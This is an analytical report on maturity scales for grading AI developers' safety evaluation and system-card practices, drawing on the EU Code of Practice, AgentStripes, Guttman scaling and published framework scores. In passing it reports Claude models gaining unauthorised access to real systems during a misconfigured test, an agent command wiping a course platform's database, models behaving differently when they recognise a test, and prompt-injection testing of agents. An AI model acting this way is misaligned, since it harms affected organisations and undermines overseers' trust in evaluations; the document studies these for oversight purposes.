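Statistical error is the easiest part. METR's template gives an example of a cyberattack threshold, which a model reaches if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Suppose a developer tests a model on 50 such challenges and it solves 20, or 40%. If the challenges are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50), or 14 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%. The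 score is below the threshold, but the test does not rule out that the model has reached it. With 200 challenges, the same score would have a margin of about 7 points, and the whole range would be below 50%.

A developer at level 3 could run the 50-challenge test exactly as written at every release without anyone noticing this problem.

Adding more challenges would not help if the testers failed to bring out what the model can do. If another team with better tools got the same model to solve 28 of the 50 challenges, the original score would have understated its ability by at least 16 points on that set. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires elicitation that matches both what people misusing the model could manage and how the developer expects people to use it. Under METR's template, testers let the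 model keep working on a task until its performance levels off or the computing costs as much as paying a skilled person to do it.

Staff can also measure errors in the test itself by reading a sample of the model's attempts and counting the tasks that were broken or scored incorrectly. They can ask the same question in several ways, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests, to see how much a result depends on wording.

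At level 5, the developer acts on these measurements. The Code requires developers to assess their frameworks at least every 12 months, covering any failures to follow them, the reasons for those failures and a plan to prevent more. Under the Code, the safety margin, which is the allowance a developer makes for being wrong, should also take account of how accurate similar assessments have been. A developer can do this only if it has kept records of what its earlier tests missed, which is one reason to place measurement at a lower level than improvement.

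A developer whose checks have found no failures has nothing to improve, and it would be perverse to keep it at level 4 for doing good work. But its checks may be too weak to find anything. An assessor could test this by asking the developer to plant a few broken tasks and seeing whether its reviewers notice them.

### Five levels for documentation

| Level | Requirement | Evidence an assessor could look for |
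| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, Published | Every release has a system card that reports the tests, results, safeguards and known limits | The cards and a list of releases |
| 2, Managed | The developer plans the work so that a reviewed card is out by the release date | Publication dates, named owners and review records |
| 3, Standardised | Every card follows a written standard for what it must contain | The standard and the cards |
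| 4, Measured | The developer measures how accurate and complete its cards are | Checks of the cards against test records |
| 5, Improved | The developer finds the causes of errors and omissions, changes how it writes cards and checks whether they become rarer | Corrections, version histories and later error counts |

The division between levels 1 and 2 is debatable. Level 1 allows late cards, the more lenient choice for developers, on the view that a card's purpose is to leave a public record. If the purpose is instead to inform people who are deciding whether to use a model, a card that appears two months after release has partly failed, and level 1 should require cards to be published on time.

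The Code's closest equivalent to a system card is the Model Report, which a company must send to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The company can take up to 15 more business days if it immediately sends an interim report explaining why it went ahead with the release, and if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

The Code's list of contents would make a good basis for the written standard at level 3. The company reports all evaluation results relevant to the risks, how staff elicited the model's abilities, how they scored the answers and, where possible, how people did on the same tasks. For each relevant evaluation, it includes at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs, chosen at random so that the company can't show only reassuring ones. The company also explains why it considers the risk acceptable and describes foreseeable conditions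 under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

A grade based on system cards could differ from one based on Model Reports. The AI Office receives Model Reports without redactions, except those that national security law requires. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The company can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary. An assessor therefore needs to say which document a grade is based on.

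To measure accuracy at level 4, staff who did not write a card could pick 40 factual claims from it and trace each one to the test records. If three don't match, the error rate is 7.5%. To measure omissions, staff would start from the records and count the relevant tests that the card leaves out, because nobody can find a missing result by reading the card.

The Code's rules on updating reports are a basis for level 5. A company has to update its report when something seriously undermines its case that the risk is acceptable, such as a serious incident or evidence that its tests no longer reflect real use. For its most capable models, it generally updates the report at least every six months. Each update has a version number, a date and a note of what changed and why. An assessor could use these notes to see whether the company keeps correcting the same kind of mistake.

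### Grading a company with three releases

Suppose a hypothetical company C releases three models in a year and an assessor wants to grade its evaluation and documentation.

The assessor first decides what to grade and over what period. A year makes sense, since the Code's assessment of a company's framework is annual. Deciding what counts as a release is harder. Under the Code, a deliberate change to a model can require a new assessment before the changed version goes on the market, so an important update may matter as much as a new model. Company C has three releases on the assessor's list, but if it had also put out a major update without testing it, the assessor would have to decide whether to count that as a fourth. The rule for counting releases needs to be in writing before anyone looks at the results.

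Some of the evidence for a grade, such as the dates of system cards, is public, but outsiders can rarely see budgets or the settings of individual tests. Signatories of the Code must be able to give the AI Office detailed descriptions of their evaluations, and must keep those descriptions for at least 10 years after a model's release. Other assessors would need access to such records too. Assessors should record what the company did not do separately from what they were unable to check.

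The assessor then rates each level of each ladder, here with a single figure for each.

| Level | Evaluation | Rating | Documentation | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Tests ran for 3 of 3 releases (100%) | F | Cards appeared for 3 of 3 releases (100%) | F |
| 2 | 27 of 30 planned owners and resources were in place (90%) | F | 1 of 3 cards was on time (33%) | P |
| 3 | Staff followed the protocol for 2 of 3 releases (67%) | L | 3 of 3 cards met the written standard (100%) | F |
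| 4 | Staff measured the quality of the tests for 1 of 3 releases (33%) | P | Nobody checked the cards' accuracy (0%) | N |
| 5 | The company changed nothing because of measured failures (0%) | N | The company changed nothing because of measured errors (0%) | N |
| **Result** | **Level 3** | | **Level 1** | |

Under the ISO rule, evaluation reaches level 3 because it is rated F at levels 1 and 2 and L at level 3. Documentation stops at level 1 because it is rated only P at level 2. Its F at level 3 does not raise the result, even though company C's cards are thorough when they appear, late.

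The lower of company C's two levels is 1, and their average is 2. Reporting only the lower level would hide the company's fairly orderly model testing, and reporting only the average would suggest level 2, which neither process is at. Only the full set of ratings shows that the company's most obvious problem is late publication. Documentation would have reached level 2 if two of the company's three cards had been on time, and level 3 if all three had.

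The last step is to record the reasons for each rating and how certain it is. With only three releases, one event can change a level. If staff had followed the protocol for only one of the three releases, evaluation would drop to level 2. It would also drop to level 2 if five of the 30 planned owners and resources were missing instead of three, since 25 out of 30 is 83%, which is an L. If the assessor counted an untested fourth release, the company would have tested three out of four, or 75%, which is an L at level 1, and evaluation would drop from level 3 to level 1.

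The documentation grade depends even more on how the assessor defines "on time". Suppose the two late cards were each ten business days late, and the company had published an interim version of each on the day of release. If the assessor allowed cards the same extra time that the Code allows Model Reports, all three cards would be on time. Documentation would rise from level 1 to level 3 even though the company had done nothing differently. A fair report would give level 1 and state the deadline used.

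### Requirements that nothing else can offset

Company C tested all three models. If it had skipped one, it would have tested 67%, which is an L, and its evaluation process would still be at level 1. That seems too generous if the untested model was the most capable of the three. A designer could prevent this with a gate, a requirement that limits the level however well the company does on everything else. For example, releasing any model untested could put evaluation at level 0 for the year.

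Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, combine gates with a score. They grade one released version of an AI agent, which is software that lets a language model use tools to carry out tasks, on eight levels from 0 to 7 "stripes". They rate 40 capabilities of the agent from 0 to 3, such as whether it has a limit on how long it can run. Each rating earns a credit:

credit = (rating ÷ 3) × strength of evidence

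Evidence from documentation receives a credit of 0.50, code usually receives 0.70, the developer's own test runs receive 0.85, and independent testing receives 1.00. The overall score is an average of these credits, with more weight on capabilities whose absence could do more harm, and every 12.5 points out of 100 add one stripe.

The formula alone would give a strong safeguard that exists only in the documentation 1 × 0.50 = 0.50, slightly more than an adequate one that is visible in the code, at 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47. The gates limit the effect of this flaw by capping the number of stripes an agent can get. An agent with an inadequate safeguard in any of six essential areas, such as keeping passwords safe or getting approval for risky actions, gets at most one stripe. No agent can get more than two until someone has shown its safety behaviours in actual runs. The developer's own runs are enough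 for up to four stripes, but seven requires independent testing.

Testers repeat each scenario at least five times, and the agent has to pass every time. To show that an agent does not obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page or an email, they need to try at least 20 attacks that the developer has not seen.

Naik and colleagues tried the model on 30 public agents, using only code and documentation. On the score alone, 19 would have earned three or four stripes. With the gates, 17 got one stripe, one got two, and the other 12 had no definite level. Loosening the gates' threshold for essential safeguards changed the level of 13 agents, whereas varying the weights and other scoring settings changed at most one. Naik and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and have not yet tested them against real failures, so the results are better evidence of how gates work than of whether these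 are the right ones.

An evaluation ladder could also use a demonstration gate. A developer could reach level 2 with plans and records, but an assessor would have to see the protocol in use before awarding level 3. The assessor might rerun a few tests and compare the results with those in the system card. Company C would stay at level 2 for evaluation until an assessor had seen its protocol in use.

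Gates need exceptions for circumstances a company cannot control. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories of the Code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is comparably safe to an established one or the company cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. METR's template suggests a public call lasting 20 business days as one such effort. If the search fails, the company increases its safety margin to account for the added uncertainty. Without such an exception, a shortage of evaluators could keep every developer from reaching a higher level.

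AgentStripes also treats missing evidence in a useful way. In all 12 undetermined cases, the language models doing the rating had not seen material they needed to judge an essential capability, although it was somewhere in the release. Naik and colleagues therefore gave a range, with the lower end as the headline. The same approach would help if company C refused to show the assessor its plans and budgets. Its evaluation level would be 1 if the assessor counted level 2 as failed, and 3 if the assessor ignored level 2. Reporting "level 1, possibly up to 3" would be more accurate than either number, and would give the company a reason to share the documents.

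The choice of evidence also affects how repeatable a grade is. When a new panel of language models judged the same evidence, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. When the evidence changed as well, 11 of 22 stayed the same. An assessor of a frontier developer will see only a small part of its records, so the report should list what the assessor examined. Naik and colleagues also require a date on every result and a fresh assessment after 12 months.

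### A level for each kind of information

Even a well-run documentation process can leave out what a reader wants to know. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) uses the term "container fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that records are sufficient because they exist. In February 2026, during a session with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, a command wiped the infrastructure of the DataTalks.Club course platform, including its database and two and a half years of student submissions. The operator restored them from backups. Public records document the deletion well, but no single record establishes under what rules or authority the agent was able to do it.

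Solozobov's model has five levels for the evidence about an AI agent's decisions:

1. People put the evidence together by hand when someone asks for it.
2. The organisation has governance documents and committees, but still reconstructs decisions by hand.
3. The system automatically records specified facts about each decision.
4. The organisation has tested whether these records can answer a set of questions.
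5. The organisation continuously monitors whether they still can.

Each kind of information gets its own level. An organisation might be at level 4 for recording who acted and level 2 for recording the basis of the decision. Its overall level for a set of questions is its lowest level among the kinds of information needed to answer them.

Solozobov tried the underlying method on 140 artificial scenarios. Average completeness of the records ranged from 54% to 100% depending on the type of system, and was lowest when several agents worked together across different computer systems. But the method gives full credit for the agent's reasoning, which nobody can reconstruct, because it accepts a record of the agent's inputs, constraints and permitted actions instead. Without that item, the lowest figure would be about 46%. The software that implements the method produced these percentages, and nobody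 independently checked its judgements, so the results show that the procedure is workable but little about how complete real records are.

The same approach would make a documentation grade more useful. Suppose company C's system cards are at level 4 for test results, level 2 for elicitation and level 1 for who approved the release. A biologist who wants to know whether the tests could have missed a dangerous ability needs both the results and the elicitation, so the relevant level is the lower of the two, 2. The relevant level is 1 for a regulator investigating who allowed the release, and 4 for a journalist who only wants to compare test scores.

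This makes the choice of questions as influential as the choice of gates. A company that chose its own questions could leave out whatever it documents badly and still report an accurate level 4. The people who will use the grade therefore have to choose the questions, and the assessor should publish them with the grade.

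## Do safety practices build on one another in the order the scale assumes?

A cumulative rule gives a lot of power to whoever orders the levels. On the evaluation ladder, a developer that measures how often its tests go wrong but has no written protocol stays at level 2. That is fair if such measurements are useless without a protocol. But if the protocol comes first only because such scales usually put it there, the developer loses two levels for no good reason.

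### Logical, causal and customary order

Some practices are logically impossible without earlier ones. A developer cannot publish test results before it has run any tests, or correct the causes of errors it has never found. An assessor who seems to have found an exception should suspect a mistake in the evidence or a badly worded requirement.

A causal dependence is weaker, because the earlier practice only makes the later one work better. Suppose a developer runs a test several times to see how much the results vary. If each team of testers chooses its own prompts and tools, some of the variation comes from those choices, and a fixed protocol would remove that part. But measuring without a protocol is still useful, because the developer might learn before writing one that the prompts affect the results a great deal and the tools hardly at all.

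Other orders are only customary, because organisations tend to adopt the practices in that sequence or a well-known standard lists them that way. When COBIT adopted ISO/IEC 15504, for example, it moved assigning responsibilities from level 3 to level 2, below having a standard process. Neither practice requires the other, since a company can appoint someone and have them write a procedure, or write the procedure first and then look for someone to run it.

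On the evaluation ladder, developers logically have to run tests before measuring the tests' quality, and measure failures before fixing the measured failures. The protocol comes before measurement for causal reasons, and owners and resources come before the protocol mostly by custom. The order of the middle steps therefore needs the most justification.

*Dependencies of Processes' Capability Levels*, a paper on models for improving software work, points out that how well one process can perform also depends on the processes around it. For example, level 4 for documentation requires an AI developer to check its system cards against its test records, which it can't do unless the people running the tests kept good records. So its documentation level depends partly on its evaluation process, even though an assessor grades the two separately.

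The order in which a company learns steps may also differ from the order in which it performs them. Under Anthropic's 2025 framework, as the Future of Life Institute describes it, preliminary testing came before comprehensive evaluation. A fourfold increase in effective computing power, or six months of fine-tuning, triggered the comprehensive evaluation. But to develop a preliminary test it can trust, a company may first have to run the comprehensive evaluation on several models and see which preliminary results predict the comprehensive ones.

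### Testing for a cumulative order

The standard test comes from the sociologist Louis Guttman. A set of yes-or-no items forms a Guttman scale if you can tell which items someone meets from how many they meet. Questions about height form a perfect Guttman scale. Anyone who answers yes to exactly two of "Are you over 150 cm?", "Are you over 160 cm?" and "Are you over 170 cm?" must have said yes to the first two.

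Real practices rarely fit so neatly, so the test counts the exceptions:

coefficient of reproducibility = 1 − (errors ÷ responses)

An error is an answer that differs from the one the scale predicts. By convention, a coefficient of at least 0.90 is good enough. Here are five hypothetical developers and five practices, in the order of the evaluation ladder:

| Developer | Runs the tests | Names owners | Follows a protocol | Measures errors | Fixes causes | Total |
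| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| E | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| F | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 3 |
| G | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| H | Yes | No | No | No | No | 1 |

Developer F has three practices, so the scale predicts that they are the first three. F lacks the third and has the fourth, which counts as two errors. Every other developer fits the predicted order. The coefficient is 1 − 2/25 = 0.92, so the practices pass the test.

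This result is less impressive than it looks, because always guessing the most common answer for each practice, without using the order, would get 19 of the 25 answers right, or 0.76. The coefficient of scalability corrects for this by measuring how much of the gap between the guessing score and a perfect score the scale closes. Here it closes 0.16 of a possible 0.24, or about two thirds. CSUN's *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, a teaching example from a Californian university, applies the same calculation to ten people and five questions. The reproducibility is 0.90, guessing gives 0.60, and the scalability is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

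The same data can also pass or fail depending on how errors are counted. CSUN finds five errors in its example. Comparing each person's answers with the pattern their total predicts, as in the table above, gives six errors and lowers the coefficient to 0.88.

*Estimating chance reproducibility in Guttman Scaling* (Kenny, 1977) gives two ways to calculate the coefficient expected by chance. The simpler one assumes the items are independent. If developers adopted the five practices independently, at the rates in the table, the expected coefficient would be about 0.82. A group of five developers would reach 0.92 or more about 28% of the time, even though no practice built on another.

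Whether the coefficient reaches the 0.90 threshold also depends on which developers are in the sample. *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* reports simulations in which the spread of the items and the people affected the coefficient, and in which reaching 0.90 implied a wide sample. If the table included three more developers with none of the five practices, the coefficient would rise from 0.92 to 0.95, because a row of five noes fits any order. In its November 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, so including them in a test based on frameworks would by itself make the practices look more cumulative.

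A high coefficient from a single date shows that some practices are common, others are rare, and companies with the rare ones usually have the common ones too. It doesn't show the order in which any company adopted them. To learn whether one practice leads to another, researchers would have to follow the same companies over time.

### Trying it on published frameworks

SaferAI's criterion scores for five companies, which the Future of Life Institute reproduced in July 2025, allow a rough test on real documents. All figures are percentages.

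| What SaferAI scored | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 28 | 27 | 17 | 33 | 5 |
| Setting a risk tolerance | 7 | 16 | 3 | 24 | 57 |
| – tolerance defined at least in words | 25 | 50 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| – at least partly in numbers | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| – fully in numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

xAI's 57% for setting a risk tolerance was more than twice the next-highest score. But the Future of Life Institute's figures for risk identification put xAI last, at 5%, with nothing at all for publishing risk models, which describe how a danger could turn into actual harm. xAI had said how much harm it would accept and very little about where the harm might come from.

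Suppose level 1 of a scale required a company to identify risks, level 2 required it to set a risk tolerance, and an assessor applied the ISO rule to these scores. All five companies would be at level 0, since none scored above 33% for identification. If the two requirements were swapped, only xAI would reach level 1. There is no logical reason to prefer either order. A company can set a limit, such as refusing to accept a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths, before it knows how those deaths might occur, although it can't tell whether it is within the limit until it knows this.

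By contrast, the scores on the three criteria for defining a tolerance fit a cumulative scale. No company scores higher for a partly numerical tolerance than for one in words, or higher for a fully numerical tolerance than for a partly numerical one. But the criteria are nested, like the questions about height, so a company that meets a harder one normally meets the easier ones too. The order is therefore weak evidence of how companies develop.

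Even when meeting one criterion entails meeting another, the more demanding one can score higher if people score each separately. SaferAI also scored whether companies defined their capability thresholds at least in words, and whether they defined them in numbers. xAI got 50% for words and 75% for numbers. This could happen if a framework named an exact benchmark score without explaining what danger it represented, though SaferAI's percentages alone don't show the reason.

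That reversal does not appear in the later scores from Stelling and colleagues. None of the twelve companies scores higher on numerical thresholds than on verbal ones, and the nested order for risk tolerance holds for all twelve. xAI's contrast between tolerance and identification has also disappeared, because its score for setting a tolerance fell to 13% and its score for identifying risks rose to 22%.

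Part of the change came from xAI, which replaced its draft framework with a final version in August 2025. The new version sets out five steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, and Stelling and colleagues consider this the best published example of a risk model in any framework. The scoring criteria also became stricter, requiring a tolerance for all risks instead of most, and xAI sets none for losing control of a model. Its limit for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it has no probability attached, so it scores zero on the two numerical criteria.

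The nested order still held with a new set of documents and seven more companies, but the most striking pattern between separate practices held for only one round of scoring.

A harder test uses practices that are not nested. SaferAI's method suggests a natural sequence: model the risks, set a tolerance, choose capability thresholds, decide how strong the safeguards must be at each threshold, and show that the result keeps risk within the tolerance. These are the July 2025 scores for one criterion at each step, using safeguards against misuse for the fourth:

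| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishes risk models | 50 | 75 | 50 | 90 | 0 |
| Sets a tolerance in words | 25 | 50 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Sets capability thresholds in words | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Says how strong safeguards must be | 75 | 90 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Shows that risk stays within the tolerance | 10 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 10 |

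If 50% or more counts as a yes, only OpenAI fits the sequence. The other four companies have two errors each, so the coefficient is 1 − 8/25 = 0.68. Guessing the most common answer at each step would score higher, at 0.76. No other order of the five steps scores above 0.84. Raising the cut-off for a yes to 75% lowers the original sequence's coefficient to 0.52.

All five companies had capability thresholds, but only three had done much to define a risk tolerance. Some companies therefore appear to have chosen their thresholds without first saying how much risk they would accept. This evidence is limited because it comes from only five companies and one choice of criteria.

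Google DeepMind's scores seem to be an exception to a logical order. A developer can't show that risk is within a tolerance it hasn't set, yet Google DeepMind got 90% for showing that its thresholds keep risk within its tolerance and 10% for having a tolerance. This is probably because the first criterion also covers whether the thresholds are grounded in risk modelling. In their later assessment, Stelling and colleagues give Google DeepMind 50% on the equivalent criterion, mainly for explaining how its security levels relate to particular threats. The criterion needs to be split before it can go on a cumulative scale.

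Other practices have no natural order. In the later scores, OpenAI gets 90% for explaining how it will bring out a model's full abilities and 0% for saying how often it will test. Naver, a Korean technology company, gets 0% and 90%. Anthropic gets 75% and 100%, so a company can do both well. But if a scale put either practice a level below the other, OpenAI or Naver would get no credit for the one it does well.

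### Exceptions that a grader would meet

An experienced team may test well without writing much down. Developer F in the first table, which measures its errors without a protocol, might be four people who have worked together for years and know how each of them sets up a test. SaferAI ran into a related problem with Anthropic, which published research in 2022 describing open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance, but didn't include the practice in its framework. Stelling and colleagues didn't count it, because the research might have been an experiment that the company later dropped.

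A level 2 rating is easier to defend as a forecast of developer F's future tests than as a description of its latest ones, because the work depends on particular people, as it did at company A. An assessor could check how much it depends on them by having a new colleague rerun an old test from the team's notes. If the result is the same, the team has most of what a protocol would provide.

The opposite case is a company whose documents are more developed than its tests. Naver promises in its framework to run an evaluation every three months, or whenever performance increases sixfold, but doesn't say how hard the testers will try to match what a real attacker could do. A company could keep to that schedule with tests too weak to find anything. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute noted that the safeguards in xAI's August 2025 framework were not linked to its threshold for acting. The evaluation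 ladder guards against this by requiring a real finding at level 1. If level 1 only required tests to take place, a company could reach the higher levels through documentation alone.

New risks are the most serious exception, because following the usual order could make the work worse. When a danger is poorly understood, researchers need to try many kinds of test, drop most of them, and change direction when a model does something unexpected. A protocol written in the first month would commit the company to the first measurements its staff thought of.

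Google DeepMind is cautious in this way about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Its framework describes its thresholds for misalignment as "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and sets no level of acceptable risk for them. SaferAI correctly marks this down as a missing tolerance, but setting an exact figure based on tests that nobody yet trusts might be worse than openly setting none.

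But companies can also wait too long for methods to mature. Cohere's framework leaves out the risk of models acting autonomously or copying themselves, partly because research on these risks lacks mature methods. If every company waited for better methods, none would help develop them. A scale that rewarded only standardised tests would encourage companies to wait, because exploratory projects take staff away from tests that count towards a level.

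One solution is to exempt a newly recognised risk from the protocol requirement for a fixed period, perhaps a year, while still requiring someone to be responsible for it and to report what they tried. Without the time limit, a company could call a risk new indefinitely. Someone also has to look for new risks. All twelve companies scored 10% or less for having a process to find risks they had not already listed, and a scale built on a fixed list would give them little reason to start looking.

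### Letting each practice have its own steps

If practices don't share a common order, a scale doesn't have to impose one. Naik and colleagues contrast staged models, which fix the practices required at each level, with focus-area models, in which each capability matures through its own steps. Van Steenbergen and colleagues described the focus-area approach in 2013. Some security standards have a similar structure. For example, OWASP SAMM, which organisations use to assess how they build secure software, has three levels for each practice.

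For safety evaluation, part of such a model might look like this:

| Practice | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bringing out a model's abilities | Testers check whether refusals lowered the score | They also give the model suitable tools and repeated attempts | They also compare their results with an outside team's |
| Timing the tests | The developer tests before every release | It also tests at fixed intervals | It also tests whenever training has used a set amount of extra computing power |
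| Finding errors in the tests | Staff read a sample of the model's attempts | They also estimate how often the tests are wrong | They also plant faulty tasks to see whether reviewers notice |

The word "also" makes each row cumulative by definition, as with SaferAI's nested criteria. A designer still has to judge which steps are harder, but only by comparing steps of the same kind. OpenAI could reach a high step in the first row and none in the second, while Naver could do the reverse, and neither would have to rank above the other. A regulator could still set a minimum, such as step 2 for the first row and step 1 for the others.

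Wolf, Schröder and colleagues found a similar problem in models that grade crypto-agility, an organisation's ability to replace its encryption methods (*Maturity²*, 2026). One organisation might have an excellent inventory of where it uses encryption but find it hard to switch methods, while another switches easily but has a poor inventory. Wolf and colleagues argue that neither is necessarily more agile. They suspect that forcing separate abilities into one sequence is part of why it is hard to define criteria for these models that different assessors would apply in the same way. They advise designers to choose explicitly between a sequence of levels and several independent dimensions.

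The main drawback of a focus-area model is that it gives a company less direction. A company at level 2 of a staged model knows what to work on next. When each practice has its own steps, the company has to choose, and *Dependencies of Processes' Capability Levels* notes that planning improvements this way is complex because the processes affect one another. A designer can restore some of the guidance by making particular steps depend on others. For instance, planting faulty tasks could count only if staff routinely read the model's attempts. Each dependency needs its own justification, but that is easier to give than a justification for the whole order of a staged model.

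### Why keep a strict order at all?

The strongest reason for a strict order is to stop companies from neglecting the basics. A company may prefer setting a numerical risk tolerance to searching for dangers it has missed, because the tolerance makes better publicity. In July 2025, xAI had by far the best score of the five companies for risk tolerance but published almost nothing about how it identified risks. A strict scale with risk identification at the bottom would have given xAI no credit for its tolerance until it had filled that gap.

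A Guttman test measures whether practices accumulate in a certain sequence, but a regulator may care more about whether they should. On this view, it hardly matters that companies don't currently follow the order. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit risk tolerance still accepts some level of risk, but does so implicitly through its choice of safeguards, which makes that level hard for outsiders to challenge. If that is right, regulators have reason to require tolerances early because companies now set thresholds first. But a designer who defends the order this way has to show what goes wrong when a company skips a step. The designer can't appeal to how organisations naturally mature and also dismiss evidence that they mature differently.

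A scale can also protect the basic practices without ranking every practice. The ML Test Score, a checklist of 28 tests for machine-learning systems that Naik and colleagues cite as a precedent, has four sections, and a system's final score is its lowest section score. A high score therefore requires doing well in every section, and the designers didn't have to decide which section comes first. The gates in AgentStripes similarly cap the level of any agent that lacks an essential safeguard. Both methods need a list of essentials, which requires far less agreement than a full ranking.

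A strict order therefore needs some further benefit, such as a sensible sequence of work, and its designers should be able to explain it. Wolf and colleagues assess models against a published set of design principles, one of which requires a theory of why organisations mature in the way the model claims. Two of the four crypto-agility models they compared met this requirement, but it was easy to meet. One of the two, from a telecommunications industry group, has no clearly defined maturity levels, so it can't have justified their order. It passed because it includes a good account of the history of encryption, the threat from quantum computers and what drives organisations to change. Those are reasons to improve, but they don't explain why one improvement should come before another.

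The designer of a scale for AI evaluation could write down the reason for each step and what happens to a company that skips it. If the only reason is custom, as with naming owners before writing a protocol, the two practices could go on the same level. A developer would still need both to move up, but could start with either.

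## Does a high level show that a developer's models are safe?

Even if the levels of a scale are in a sensible order, a high level is only evidence about how a developer works. To conclude that the developer's models are safe, a reader also has to infer that a well-run process produced accurate results, and that those results show an acceptable risk. Either inference can be wrong without any change in the level.

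As Walker and colleagues complained, COBIT 4.1's maturity attributes don't cover whether a process achieves its purpose. They come closest at level 4, where a company measures how effective the process is and links the results to its business goals. But a company can measure this carefully and find that the process works poorly. Walker and colleagues' extra rating for process performance works well when people can see whether the process did its job, for example whether a backup restored the lost files. The rating is harder to apply to a test for dangerous capabilities, which has done its job if its finding is correct, because nobody can simply look up the correct finding.

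### How a repeatable test can be wrong

Weak elicitation is the most familiar cause of test results that are consistent but wrong. If the protocol gives the model one attempt at each task, but a real attacker would let it try a hundred times, every run will understate the model's abilities by a similar amount. The scores will agree closely, so an assessor who checks only for consistency will judge the testing favorably.

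A test can also have little to do with the threat. Suppose a developer worries that its model could help someone shut down a power grid, and tests whether the model can find bugs in short programs. If staff follow the protocol, calculate the margin of error and repair faulty tasks, the developer might reach level 5 on the evaluation ladder, even though nobody has explained how the score relates to an attack that takes weeks and involves many systems.

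A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this among the problems that may be more common than the company believes.

Sometimes the test environment is wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Running such a test as written for every release would repeat the mistake.

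Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident, and staff noticed the omission in August while preparing material for METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Level 5 is meant to reward this kind of follow-up, but the episode also shows how easily a company can miss a failure on its first search, even when it knows what to look for.

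The share of dangerous models that a test catches matters more than how consistently staff run it. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. If it catches 90% of the dangerous models, it clears 10 dangerous models and 810 harmless ones, so about 1.2% of the cleared models are dangerous. If it catches half, the figure is 5.8%. If it catches only 10%, the figure is 10%, the same as before the test. A developer could reach level 3 with any of these tests. Level 4 should reveal the difference, but only if the developer can learn what its tests missed, such as from a stronger outside team or an incident after release.

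### The missing argument

Only three of the seven companies that experts graded for the Future of Life Institute in summer 2025 had reported substantive tests for large-scale dangers. One of the experts complained that, for those three, the reasoning linking a test to a risk, with its limitations, "is usually absent". The same expert had "very low confidence" that companies were detecting dangerous capabilities in time to prevent significant harm. The institute advised Anthropic, which had the best grade for risk assessment, to explain in its model cards why each test is relevant to a particular risk.

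The Future of Life Institute does not repeat the complaint in the executive summary of the summer 2026 edition. It now credits Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests for autonomous research and scheming, and OpenAI with a broader set of tests. Between the two summers, OpenAI's grade for risk assessment rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind's from C− to C+, while Anthropic's was C+ both times.

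This is modest evidence of progress. Only four of the seven experts on the 2026 panel had also served in summer 2025, and because individual grades are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewer who complained was among them. A related problem with danger thresholds also remains. The institute still asks Anthropic to tie its thresholds to risk, and says that xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision. Even an accurate test may have no effect if the developer hasn't decided what to do with the result.

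A maturity scale could require the missing argument. For each test, the developer would write down which threat it concerns, what result would be reassuring and why, and what the test can't detect. This requirement belongs at level 1, because without the argument a finding of "no danger" has no clear meaning. An assessor can easily check that the argument exists, but judging whether it is sound takes someone who understands the threat.

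### A correct conclusion from a weak process

A company's conclusion can be right even when its evidence is poor. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6.

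METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Level 4 of the documentation ladder requires a routine comparison of the report with the survey records, which would catch that kind of mistake. But METR also objected that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that the argument left out how much AI might speed up research before it could automate all of it. The comparison would not catch these problems, because the report described those features of the survey and the argument accurately.

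METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion anyway. Since the model's release, METR's own tests had suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. METR would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. A grade for Anthropic's process would have reflected the weak survey, but most readers of the grade would have wanted to know about the risk.

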